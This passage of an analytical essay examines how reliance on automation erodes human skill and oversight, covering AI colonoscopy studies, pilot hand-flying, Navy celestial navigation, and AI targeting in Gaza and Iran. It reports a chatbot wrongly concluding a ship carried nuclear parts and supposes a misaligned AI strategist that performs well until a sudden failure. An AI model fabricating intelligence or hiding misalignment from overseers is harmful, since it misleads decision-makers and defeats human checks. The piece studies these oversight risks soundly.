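The study cannot show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres more room for other patients. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards. Busier doctors may have hurried, but there are no data on how long they spent looking for adenomas while withdrawing the camera.

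The patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower detection, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal differences and other trends could have affected a comparison of three-month periods in a single country.

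Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, of 12.1 points. Similarly, the rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI would have helped to separate the effect of AI from the other possible causes.

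### Trials and later studies

The evidence that AI helps while it is switched on is much stronger. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that doctors missed fewer adenomas with AI in tandem trials, in which each patient is examined twice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials overstate the benefit, because using AI on other days may already have made doctors in the comparison groups worse.

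*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that results in routine practice have been less consistent. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is partly because doctors use the system differently. They interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert, mid-career ones treated the AI as a safety net, and most late-career ones switched it off because the false alarms distracted them. The sample is tiny, but the pattern matters for fallback capacity because the doctors who rely on AI most will have to replace today's experts.

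The best-known evidence against deskilling comes from a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), the study followed endoscopists for three years and analysed more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved even when working without AI, and the others did not get worse. But the study covered a single centre and included no beginners, and some of the AI system's developers were on the research team.

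A letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found large adenomas more often when the AI was off, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the system may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may also have differed in ways that the matching missed.

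*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) reports that a prospective trial found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. A few months of AI use could plausibly make doctors less skilled at colonoscopy, but the present evidence does not settle whether it does. Hospitals have good reason to monitor for deskilling, but not yet to give up a tool that improves detection.

### What the fall could mean for patients

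Taken at face value, the Polish result means that doctors working without AI would miss an adenoma in 60 more patients out of every 1,000 (confidence interval 16 to 105), and these patients would believe their bowel was clear.

Doctors with higher detection rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. If each percentage point lost from the detection rate raised the risk of a later cancer by 3%, a six-point fall would raise it by about 19%, with a confidence interval from about 5% to 36%. If five in every 1,000 patients would otherwise have developed cancer after a colonoscopy, the six-point fall would add about one more per 1,000.

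The real effect could be smaller. Most adenomas never become cancers, and the Polish doctors found advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, about as often as before. The link between detection rates and cancer may also be partly indirect. A high detection rate is a sign that a doctor examines the whole bowel carefully, and this care may prevent cancers that the rate does not measure. The link would probably still apply if AI use made doctors less careful, but it would exaggerate the harm if they only missed a few more tiny growths.

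The same uncertainty affects the benefits of AI. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* reports an analysis of more than 3 million colonoscopy records, which found more adenomas and fewer later cancers in 2022–2025 than in 2015–2019. But much else in medicine changed between those periods. Although a machine can be better on the usual measure, the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from the disease.

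### From the clinic to the command post

Commanders would face some of the same legal pressure as doctors. They don't face malpractice suits, but an inquiry would ask an officer to explain rejecting a plan with a lower forecast of deaths, and would seldom ask for an explanation of following one. A ministry could give officers some protection by adopting Berz's conditions and declaring that they have no duty to defer until an independent body has approved the AI system for that kind of operation and the staff can understand the reasons for its plan.

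Monoculture is also a military problem, and it may be worse in war because adversaries adapt. Froomkin and colleagues assume that nobody has a reason to game a diagnostic system, and tumours do not adapt to the software. But an enemy who worked out how a military AI system planned could exploit the same weakness in every operation.

Mistakes are much easier to discover in medicine than in war. Doctors can learn how their patients fared, even if it takes years, and laboratories examine the tissue that doctors remove. Hospitals also have thousands of similar cases and can switch the AI on and off to compare results. The Polish comparison used 1,443 colonoscopies and still left a wide range of possible effects. A ministry that makes 200 operational decisions a year would need about seven years to collect as many cases, and by then both the AI system and the enemy would have changed. It could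 run such comparisons for routine work such as supply planning, but not for whole campaigns, because wars are too few and too different from one another.

The ministry has one advantage over American hospitals, which compete on cost and answer to many courts and insurers. Froomkin and colleagues suggest that countries with centralised health systems might be able to solve the problem by administrative order. A ministry can order some of its staff to keep planning and reviewing without AI, and pay for drills to restore lost skills.

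## Hand-flying and celestial navigation: skills lost and restored

How much an army loses by deferring to AI depends on whether it can regain the ability to make those decisions itself. Airlines have spent more than a decade trying to keep pilots able to fly by hand, and the US Navy revived celestial navigation after it had stopped teaching it.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigators, the BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The airspeed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit, and the two copilots made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft. It went from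 cruising at 35,000 feet to hitting the ocean within four and a half minutes (AeroSafety World, 2012).

The crash fits Bainbridge's irony of automation, since the autopilot did the routine flying and handed control to the crew when flying became difficult. It is weaker evidence that automation had eroded the crew's skills, because they may never have had the skills they needed. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court blamed them for not dealing sooner with known risks, including icing of the probes and inadequate pilot training. Both companies said they would appeal, according to DW. If the court is right about the training, a refresher course would not have been enough, because it can only restore skills that pilots once learned.

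### What pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

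The pilots could still fly well by hand. When they flew the arrival with neither aid, they strayed off course in only one of 48 attempts. They missed somewhat more of their assigned speeds and altitudes than with the autopilot on, but the difference was not statistically significant.

They did much worse at keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next. Without the flight computer and its map, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing with no significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading as they climbed away.

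Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that would have alerted pilots to instrument faults, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the false reading.

| Faulty instrument | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Followed the false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
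| Airspeed indicator | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The airspeed failure resembled the one on Air France 447, and no instrument gave a correct speed. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Eight solved the problem after at most two warnings, while the others had between four and 13. Pilots who said they practised puzzling failures in training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones.

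The pilots whose minds wandered most during the session also made the most navigation errors and set off the most stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. If so, an officer who works through an AI system's plan will stay more competent than one who only signs it. But a correlation among 16 people is weak support for this, and the attentive pilots may have been better to begin with.

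The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had worked without automation, so it does not measure how much skill these pilots had lost. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study that did measure a loss and found the same pattern. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and retested them. Well-learned control skills held up, but memory for procedures and the ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

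*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about hand control. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand without automated guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. This is compatible with the result from Casner and colleagues, because they counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, and a pilot can become less precise long before making an error of that size.

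Pilots may not notice their skills declining. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an older study in which pilots believed they were still highly skilled but flew every manoeuvre below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. A ministry would therefore have to test whether its planners are still competent rather than rely on their own assessment.

### What regulators did

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that errors in manual flying were increasing. Its notice, *Manual Flight Operations*, encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low, but did not require it.

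The FAA then made some of the practice compulsory. According to its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), US airline training must now cover flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, as well as preventing and recovering from stalls. The FAA's current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), links errors in unusual situations to weak cognitive skills, as Casner's results would suggest. It recommends surprising pilots in training, because exercises they already know may not reveal their true skill. It also encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand occasionally, though this advice is not binding.

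The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) also recommends practice, but advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots can safely get it on commercial flights. EASA decided the problem did not justify a binding directive. It notes that some European airlines require full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

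The FAA advises against quotas for hand-flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them, and wants captains to decide case by case. This makes hand-flying what Tenenbaum and Raffman call a vague project, and a captain can usually find some small reason to put it off.

Recent evidence suggests that many pilots practise hand-flying too little. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines, presented by the training specialist Sunjoo Advani as part of work with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Most of the airlines favoured practice on real flights, but respondents said that many airlines discourage or forbid it. Some pilots avoid it because the airline's data monitoring might flag an imprecise approach. Like a doctor who could be sued for overriding an AI system, they face less personal risk if they leave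 the task to the machine. The least experienced pilots, who have the most to learn, also tend to practise least.

About 30% of the airlines admitted knowing little about their own pilots' proficiency. Separate data from one non-European airline showed that 25–30% of its pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, which is a sign of poor technique, though the landings were not necessarily bad.

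The survey is small and does not test whether the rules prevent accidents. The FAA's *Survey of Industry’s Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2022) shows that the agency was still preparing to ask US operators how far they had adopted its 2017 advice. The compulsory simulator exercises may have worked better than the voluntary practice because captains cannot put them off, but the accident figures cannot isolate their effect.

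### Safer flights with rustier pilots

Flying has become safer despite these worries. Airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). For the roughly 38.7 million flights made in 2025 (Asian Aviation, *IATA*), the earlier rate would mean about 11 fatal accidents a year and the later rate about seven.

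The falling accident rate is the best argument for automation, because it already includes any crashes that result from lost skills. If automation prevents more crashes than deskilling causes, airlines should keep using it even if their pilots get somewhat worse. EASA says automation has contributed substantially to safety. However, airlines already relied heavily on autopilots in 2012, so much of the improvement since then probably has other causes. The figures also don't show that pilots have to lose skill for automation to save lives. An airline can use the autopilot on most flights and still pay for more hand-flying practice.

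Loss of control in flight is the type of accident most closely related to hand-flying. IATA, the airlines' association, counted no such accidents in 2025, which had happened only once before, according to Asian Aviation. But ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, attributes nearly a third of that year's fatal accidents in its high-risk categories to loss of control in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. The two organisations evidently count differently, so one good year in IATA's figures is little evidence that the new training has worked.

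Airlines can also accept a risk that a defence ministry should not. If a crew lacks the skill to recover, one aircraft crashes, investigators find out why, and other airlines can learn from it. The ministry in the worked example risks a single failure that kills 10 million people. A falling casualty rate in ordinary operations would not show that this risk was worth taking.

### How the US Navy brought back the sextant

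In celestial navigation, a navigator measures the angles of stars and other bodies with a sextant, then works out the ship's position from an almanac and tables. Midshipmen at the US Naval Academy learned to do this for more than a century. By 1995, Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites could locate a ship to within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant might get within 1.5 miles. The Academy cut its full course in 1998, according to AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. In 2006, the Academy dropped the subject entirely and the Navy ended all such training in the fleet.

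GPS was the better choice on practically every voyage. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers studied the stars for two weeks in 2004 before navigating a cruiser, and he never needed a sextant. But when he later taught navigation at the Naval Academy, he said the result of all those sensible choices to rely on GPS was that "there's no backup".

The Navy resumed celestial navigation training for ship navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy resumed classes in the summer of 2015. The order came from the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, according to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015). AP attributes the change to the growing threat of cyberattacks. Arneson writes that satellite malfunctions, electrical failures and other faults could also leave a ship without GPS, and that cyberattacks are not the most likely cause.

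The Navy was able to do this partly because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the skill, and one of its instructors shared materials with the Naval Academy. The method was also recorded in a standard textbook, which the new classes used. The Naval Academy still had its sextants, although people had asked for them when the old course ended.

The threat was easy to understand, so the Navy acted before losing a ship to it. The training also took only three hours of an existing Academy course. Practice at sea puts nobody at risk, since navigators can leave GPS on and check their answers against it.

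An earlier attempt to preserve celestial navigation had failed. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, founded the Navigation Foundation in the early 1980s to sustain the skill and keep in touch with people who had taught it. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak, but it disbanded in 2002 because, as Carraway put it, the old navigators had all died. A ministry that keeps a reserve of expert planners will have the same problem unless those planners train successors.

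### How far this counts against a ratchet

The Navy's experience shows that an organisation can reverse a handover even when the machine is still far better. The US Coast Guard Academy also dropped celestial navigation from 2005 to 2008 and later restored it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Instill Fundamentals Seamanship and Navigation*. These cases are good evidence against the claim that every handover is permanent.

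The restoration is weaker evidence against a ratchet that merely makes a return harder. The Naval Academy took nine years to resume classes, needed outside help, and restored much less than it had given up. AP points out that three hours of theory will not make students skilled with a sextant, although nearly 600 midshipmen a year also see the method in use during summer training at sea. In 2015 the Navy had a course it could expand, but its fleet could not navigate confidently without GPS.

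The case counts more heavily against the first premise of the argument from repetition, that each deferral weakens people's ability to do without the machine. The Navy did not have to give up GPS to revive the sextant, because ships can rely on satellites for every voyage while their officers practise the older method. People can defer every time and still keep that ability if they can practise with little effort and without acting on the result.

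### Whether strategic judgement could return

Strategic judgement would be much harder to restore. Planning a campaign resembles the skills that faded in Casner's pilots more than those that lasted. A planner has to keep track of a changing situation, think ahead and notice when a report does not fit. Mengelkoch found that people must practise these abilities often, however well they first learned them.

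Military textbooks and histories would survive, but they contain no equivalent of navigation tables, which let anyone who follows the steps work out a position. A navigator can check that position within minutes, while a planner may wait months for the outcome of an operation. The stars are also as predictable as they were in 1998, but a planning method from before the AI system might no longer work against an enemy who had since adopted AI.

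The ministry might also see no reason to reopen the staff college. It is easy to foresee an enemy jamming GPS, and a crew would often notice that the signal had gone. But a misaligned AI strategist could keep producing good results until one operation went badly, with no earlier sign of a problem.

Even a ministry that recognised the danger could act too late. Suppose an officer needs 20 years of practice to become a senior planner and retires after 30 years of service. Ten years after the staff stop planning, everyone who had completed those 20 years will have retired. The Naval Academy took almost ten years to bring back three hours of lessons in celestial navigation. The ministry could recall retired officers or borrow planners from an ally whose staff still planned, but only for a while.

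Major wars are rare, so armies have often had to prepare commanders in peacetime, through study and exercises. If that produced adequate commanders before, it could do so again, and a superior AI strategist might speed up the process by playing the enemy in thousands of war games. But earlier staff colleges could usually draw on teachers who had planned operations themselves. Officers who learned mainly from the AI would get their idea of a good plan from the system they were supposed to be able to correct.

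A ministry could therefore probably rebuild a staff that writes workable plans, but it should not count on rebuilding one that can tell when a superior AI strategist is wrong. It would do better to keep its current planners in practice and to make that practice compulsory, since airline pilots who can choose when to practise often put it off.

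## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

When an army uses AI to choose targets, human control can weaken within weeks, because the software proposes targets faster than people can check them. Pilots and navigators who stop practicing lose their skills more slowly, over months or years. Israel used a system called Lavender in Gaza from 2023, and the United States used the Maven Smart System in its 2026 war with Iran. Both are decision-support systems, so a person still had to approve the attacks. Both militaries keep the details secret, so much of the evidence comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

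### How Lavender scores people

The Lavender software gives nearly every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The main account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. They said the software learns the characteristics of known militants and then looks for those characteristics in everyone else.

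Human Rights Watch (2024) gave a similar description based on different sources. It relied on a 2023 presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and a 2021 book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. The book lists features that could raise a person's score, such as sharing a chat group with a suspected militant or often changing phones or addresses, as many civilians fleeing a war do.

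Sariel's book describes people as a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. According to the six officers, in earlier wars the army attacked militants in their homes only if they were senior. An officer had to cross-check the evidence on each one, which was manageable for a few dozen names. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. Checking that many names would take one officer more than 18 working years at an hour each, or about five working weeks at 20 seconds each.

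### How approval shrank to 20 seconds

The officers said that they at first used Lavender only as an aid and checked its results. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff examined several hundred of its selections by hand and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then told officers to treat a selection much like an order, with no need to look at the underlying intelligence.

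When the target was a junior militant, the only remaining check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each name and said he added nothing beyond a "stamp of approval". The check could not detect an error that B. considered common, where a militant had given his phone to a son or brother.

These officers still knew how to investigate a suspect, but their commanders stopped asking them to because the system had a good record. *What is Human in Judgment?* warns about this institutional failure.

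Pressure for more targets made things worse. B. said that on days with too few names, the army lowered the score at which a person became a target, and the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers. The 90% figure came from a sample of a different list, so it was of little use for this one. Another officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a target had gone home, often to his family. Two of the officers said that for a time the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so even a strike on a correctly identified target could kill a whole family.

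The officers disagree about how long this lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said the army approved the unchecked use of Lavender about two weeks in and widened the list some weeks later. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people the system marked, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

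According to the officers, the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk by April 2024, partly because of American pressure. The practice was therefore reversible, but outside pressure and a shortage of bombs and intact homes brought about the change, not the people approving the names.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejected much of this. In a statement published as The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. A few months earlier, the military had acknowledged using automatic tools to produce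 targets quickly, according to an interview with the investigation's author copied in the AI Incident Database.

The military's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with Unit 8200's own presentation, which described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The rest of the reply could be true alongside the officers' account, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. An analyst can be required to verify information independently and still lack the time to do it.

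*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully check the claims unless Israel gives access to its systems. There is strong evidence that Israel has a tool that scores people. The sample and its 10% error rate come from the accounts of unnamed officers, and the 20-second figure seems to come from one of them.

### What 90% accuracy leaves out

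Even if the 90% figure is right, it does not establish premise 1 of the single-case argument, that the machine is demonstrably better than the available people. That would require a comparison, and the officers gave no error rate for targets that people had identified themselves. The figure also concerns only whether someone was linked to Hamas, not whether an attack was lawful or how many other people would die in it.

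Without Lavender, human staff would realistically have produced a much shorter list than its 37,000 names. At a 10% error rate, 37,000 names include 3,700 mistakes. Suppose that officers working by hand could have processed 1,000 names and got 20% of them wrong, making 200 mistakes. Lavender would have half their error rate but still wrongly mark more than 18 times as many people. Herrmann and colleagues' idea of reach covers this case, because a more capable system changes how many decisions are made.

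The Israeli military told the Associated Press (2025) that its AI tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy". Even if the error rate has not risen, attacking more targets could increase the number of wrongful attacks.

### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, is the US military's main AI system for command and control. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes how it combines surveillance, intelligence and other data to help staff identify targets. According to The New York Times (2026), Maven works with other software, including Anthropic's language model Claude, which helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

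US forces struck about 1,000 targets on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds over 24 hours. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) takes the total from Bloomberg, which reported that Maven made the barrage possible.

The work did not have to be as rushed as that rate suggests. American officials had been developing Iranian targets for years and reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists in the weeks before the war. Unlike the officers in Gaza, they could do much of the checking before the strikes began.

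The number of targets still matters, because rare errors become likely over many strikes. Suppose that one target in 1,000 is a school or a clinic, and that such errors are independent. An army that strikes 50 targets has about a 5% chance of hitting at least one school or clinic. If it strikes 1,000, the chance is about 63%. Parfit makes the same point with his example of the reactor engineer.

### The school in Minab

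On that first day, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian casualties, has identified 157 people who died by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media had reported a higher toll, but in April a local prosecutor revised it to 156.

Video evidence, independent of unnamed officials, indicates that the missiles were American. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The US government had not formally accepted blame by July, according to the Associated Press (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published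 its inquiry as of 23 October, and that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

The school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. The Washington Post (2026) examined satellite images with outside experts and found that the site gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. Anyone who looked at recent images could therefore have seen that the building's use had probably changed years earlier.

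The evidence that the Americans were relying on an old file comes mostly from unnamed sources. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings appeared in the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relies on the same CNN reporting. President Trump has said on the record that old intelligence might have been a cause, but that there may never be a conclusive report.

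AI's part in the strike is less clear. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus, who is not known to have been part of the inquiry, said he believed that a human made the final decision. Both may be right, since a human could have approved Maven's recommendation. Investigators have considered whether AI was to blame, but their conclusions are not public.

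If CNN's sources are right, the software flagged the problem and commanders went ahead anyway, so this was not a typical case of automation bias. The commanders already had the authority and a reason to stop, so requiring another person's approval would have made little difference.

The planners also seem to have had enough time to check the targets. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare each of the 1,000 targets with recent images, the check would take 500 hours, or one working day for 63 analysts. The full list of potential targets was longer, but the planners had weeks. A check of this size looks feasible, so Article 57 probably required it.

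### What the military did afterwards

The US military normally reviews a strike in three stages. According to Cohen's three sources, the first two stages took about a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts usually go through all the relevant intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered that stage. The sources also said that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had let investigators interview only a handful of officers, although commanders still attacking Iran could have learned from the interviews.

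A US official, also unnamed, told CNN instead that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years. Both accounts are plausible. But people can cut off independent information about results as effectively as software can, and the agency's analysts had a reason to be wary of delivering bad news. A year earlier, they had contradicted the president's claims about the damage to Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

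Palantir has since upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Keating. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

Software is well suited to finding old files among thousands of targets, but this does not fix the failure that CNN's sources described, because commanders can ignore a better warning too. Blocking any target with an expired file until a named officer reviews it would be more effective. The new check also needs separate data. If it uses the same records as the recommendation, it will repeat their errors, much as three groups of Patriot operators made the same mistake from similar radar data.

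### The Chinese ship

During the same war, a false report prepared with AI nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, CNN revealed in September 2026. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

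The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation.

The account relies on four unnamed people, two of whom gave the details about the boarding party. One called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", which is a personal judgement. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Central Command had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

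Human checking only just worked here. Boarding a ship takes hours, and a commander can call it off at almost any point, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike. Boarding a Chinese ship is also unusual and dangerous enough for senior officials to ask where the information came from, which they don't do for one building on a list of 1,000.

The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first, because a report in the usual format looks as if someone has already verified it, and a chatbot's answer doesn't. CNN found that different parts of the military use different systems and have no single standard for verifying what AI produces. A requirement to mark AI-generated claims and link them to their original sources would have added a few minutes to the analyst's work.

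### Who is left to check

The Pentagon's office for promoting the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, about four years after the department adopted it. A working council on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

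These findings come from a published audit, unlike the accounts of Minab and the ship. The office does not approve strikes, so the vacancies do not explain what happened at Minab. It does slower, more general work, including helping the military put its AI principles into practice. But a ministry that wants to measure how often its systems err, and whether its officers notice, needs staff assigned to that work.

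There is less evidence about the staff who do the targeting, and the best of it concerns Unit 8200. Misbar (2025), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that under Sariel and other commanders the unit cut Arabic-language specialists and removed leaders who resisted AI. According to one unnamed source, 60% of its personnel worked in engineering and technology by October 2023, twice the share of a decade earlier. This figure describes the unit's composition, not its size, and does not show whether American targeting staffs have shrunk.

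The unit's mix of staff matters because language specialists can catch errors that engineers cannot. An army that replaces its linguists with software loses the people most likely to notice these errors. For example, Hamas members often used "batikh", the Arabic for watermelon, as code for a bomb. According to The Jerusalem Post, an internal audit found that the unit's software could not tell different conversations about "batikh" apart.

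The unit may also have become worse at passing on doubts. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues* reports that the emphasis on technology eroded a "culture of warning", in which junior analysts could easily brief top commanders. Two former senior commanders partly blamed the focus on AI for the failure to foresee the 7 October attack. Intelligence failures have many causes, though, and the commanders may be inclined to blame AI if they had lost an internal argument over it.

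### Faster tools and a new command

American tools are becoming faster still. In June 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described a system of software agents designed to suggest new targets almost at once. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

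On 30 September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending the president a nominee to lead the command. The command should have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

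The command would build and field large numbers of unmanned weapons, not choose targets, but it could still contribute to a ratchet. The memo calls for career fields in robotics, and people whose promotions and budgets depend on unmanned weapons will have reasons to oppose a return to older methods, even if the weapons perform poorly. More drones would also create more demand for targets. The command does not yet exist, so it is too early to say whether this will happen.

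### The case for these systems

Armies have good reasons to want such tools. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the faster Israel can find and destroy an enemy's weapons, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. A faster army can also protect its own soldiers, for example by destroying a rocket launcher before it fires. In such cases, Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk gives commanders a reason to use the faster system.

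AI could also make attacks more precise. The Israeli military told The Washington Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate, though it has not released data that would let outsiders check these claims. RUSI accepts that AI could improve targeting but judges that Israel used it in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

People also make bad decisions without AI. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who failed to question or explain where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. At Minab, an out-of-date file could also have misled staff who worked entirely on paper, and a paper process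 would not have produced a warning.

These are strong arguments for using the software, but they don't justify cutting the checks. A launcher may move within minutes and a building won't, so an army can defer quickly to the software on launchers and take longer to check buildings. Finding targets faster also frees staff time, which an army can use to check its existing targets or to work on more of them. In Gaza, if the officers are right, the army used nearly all of that time on more targets.

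### Commanders who rarely plan

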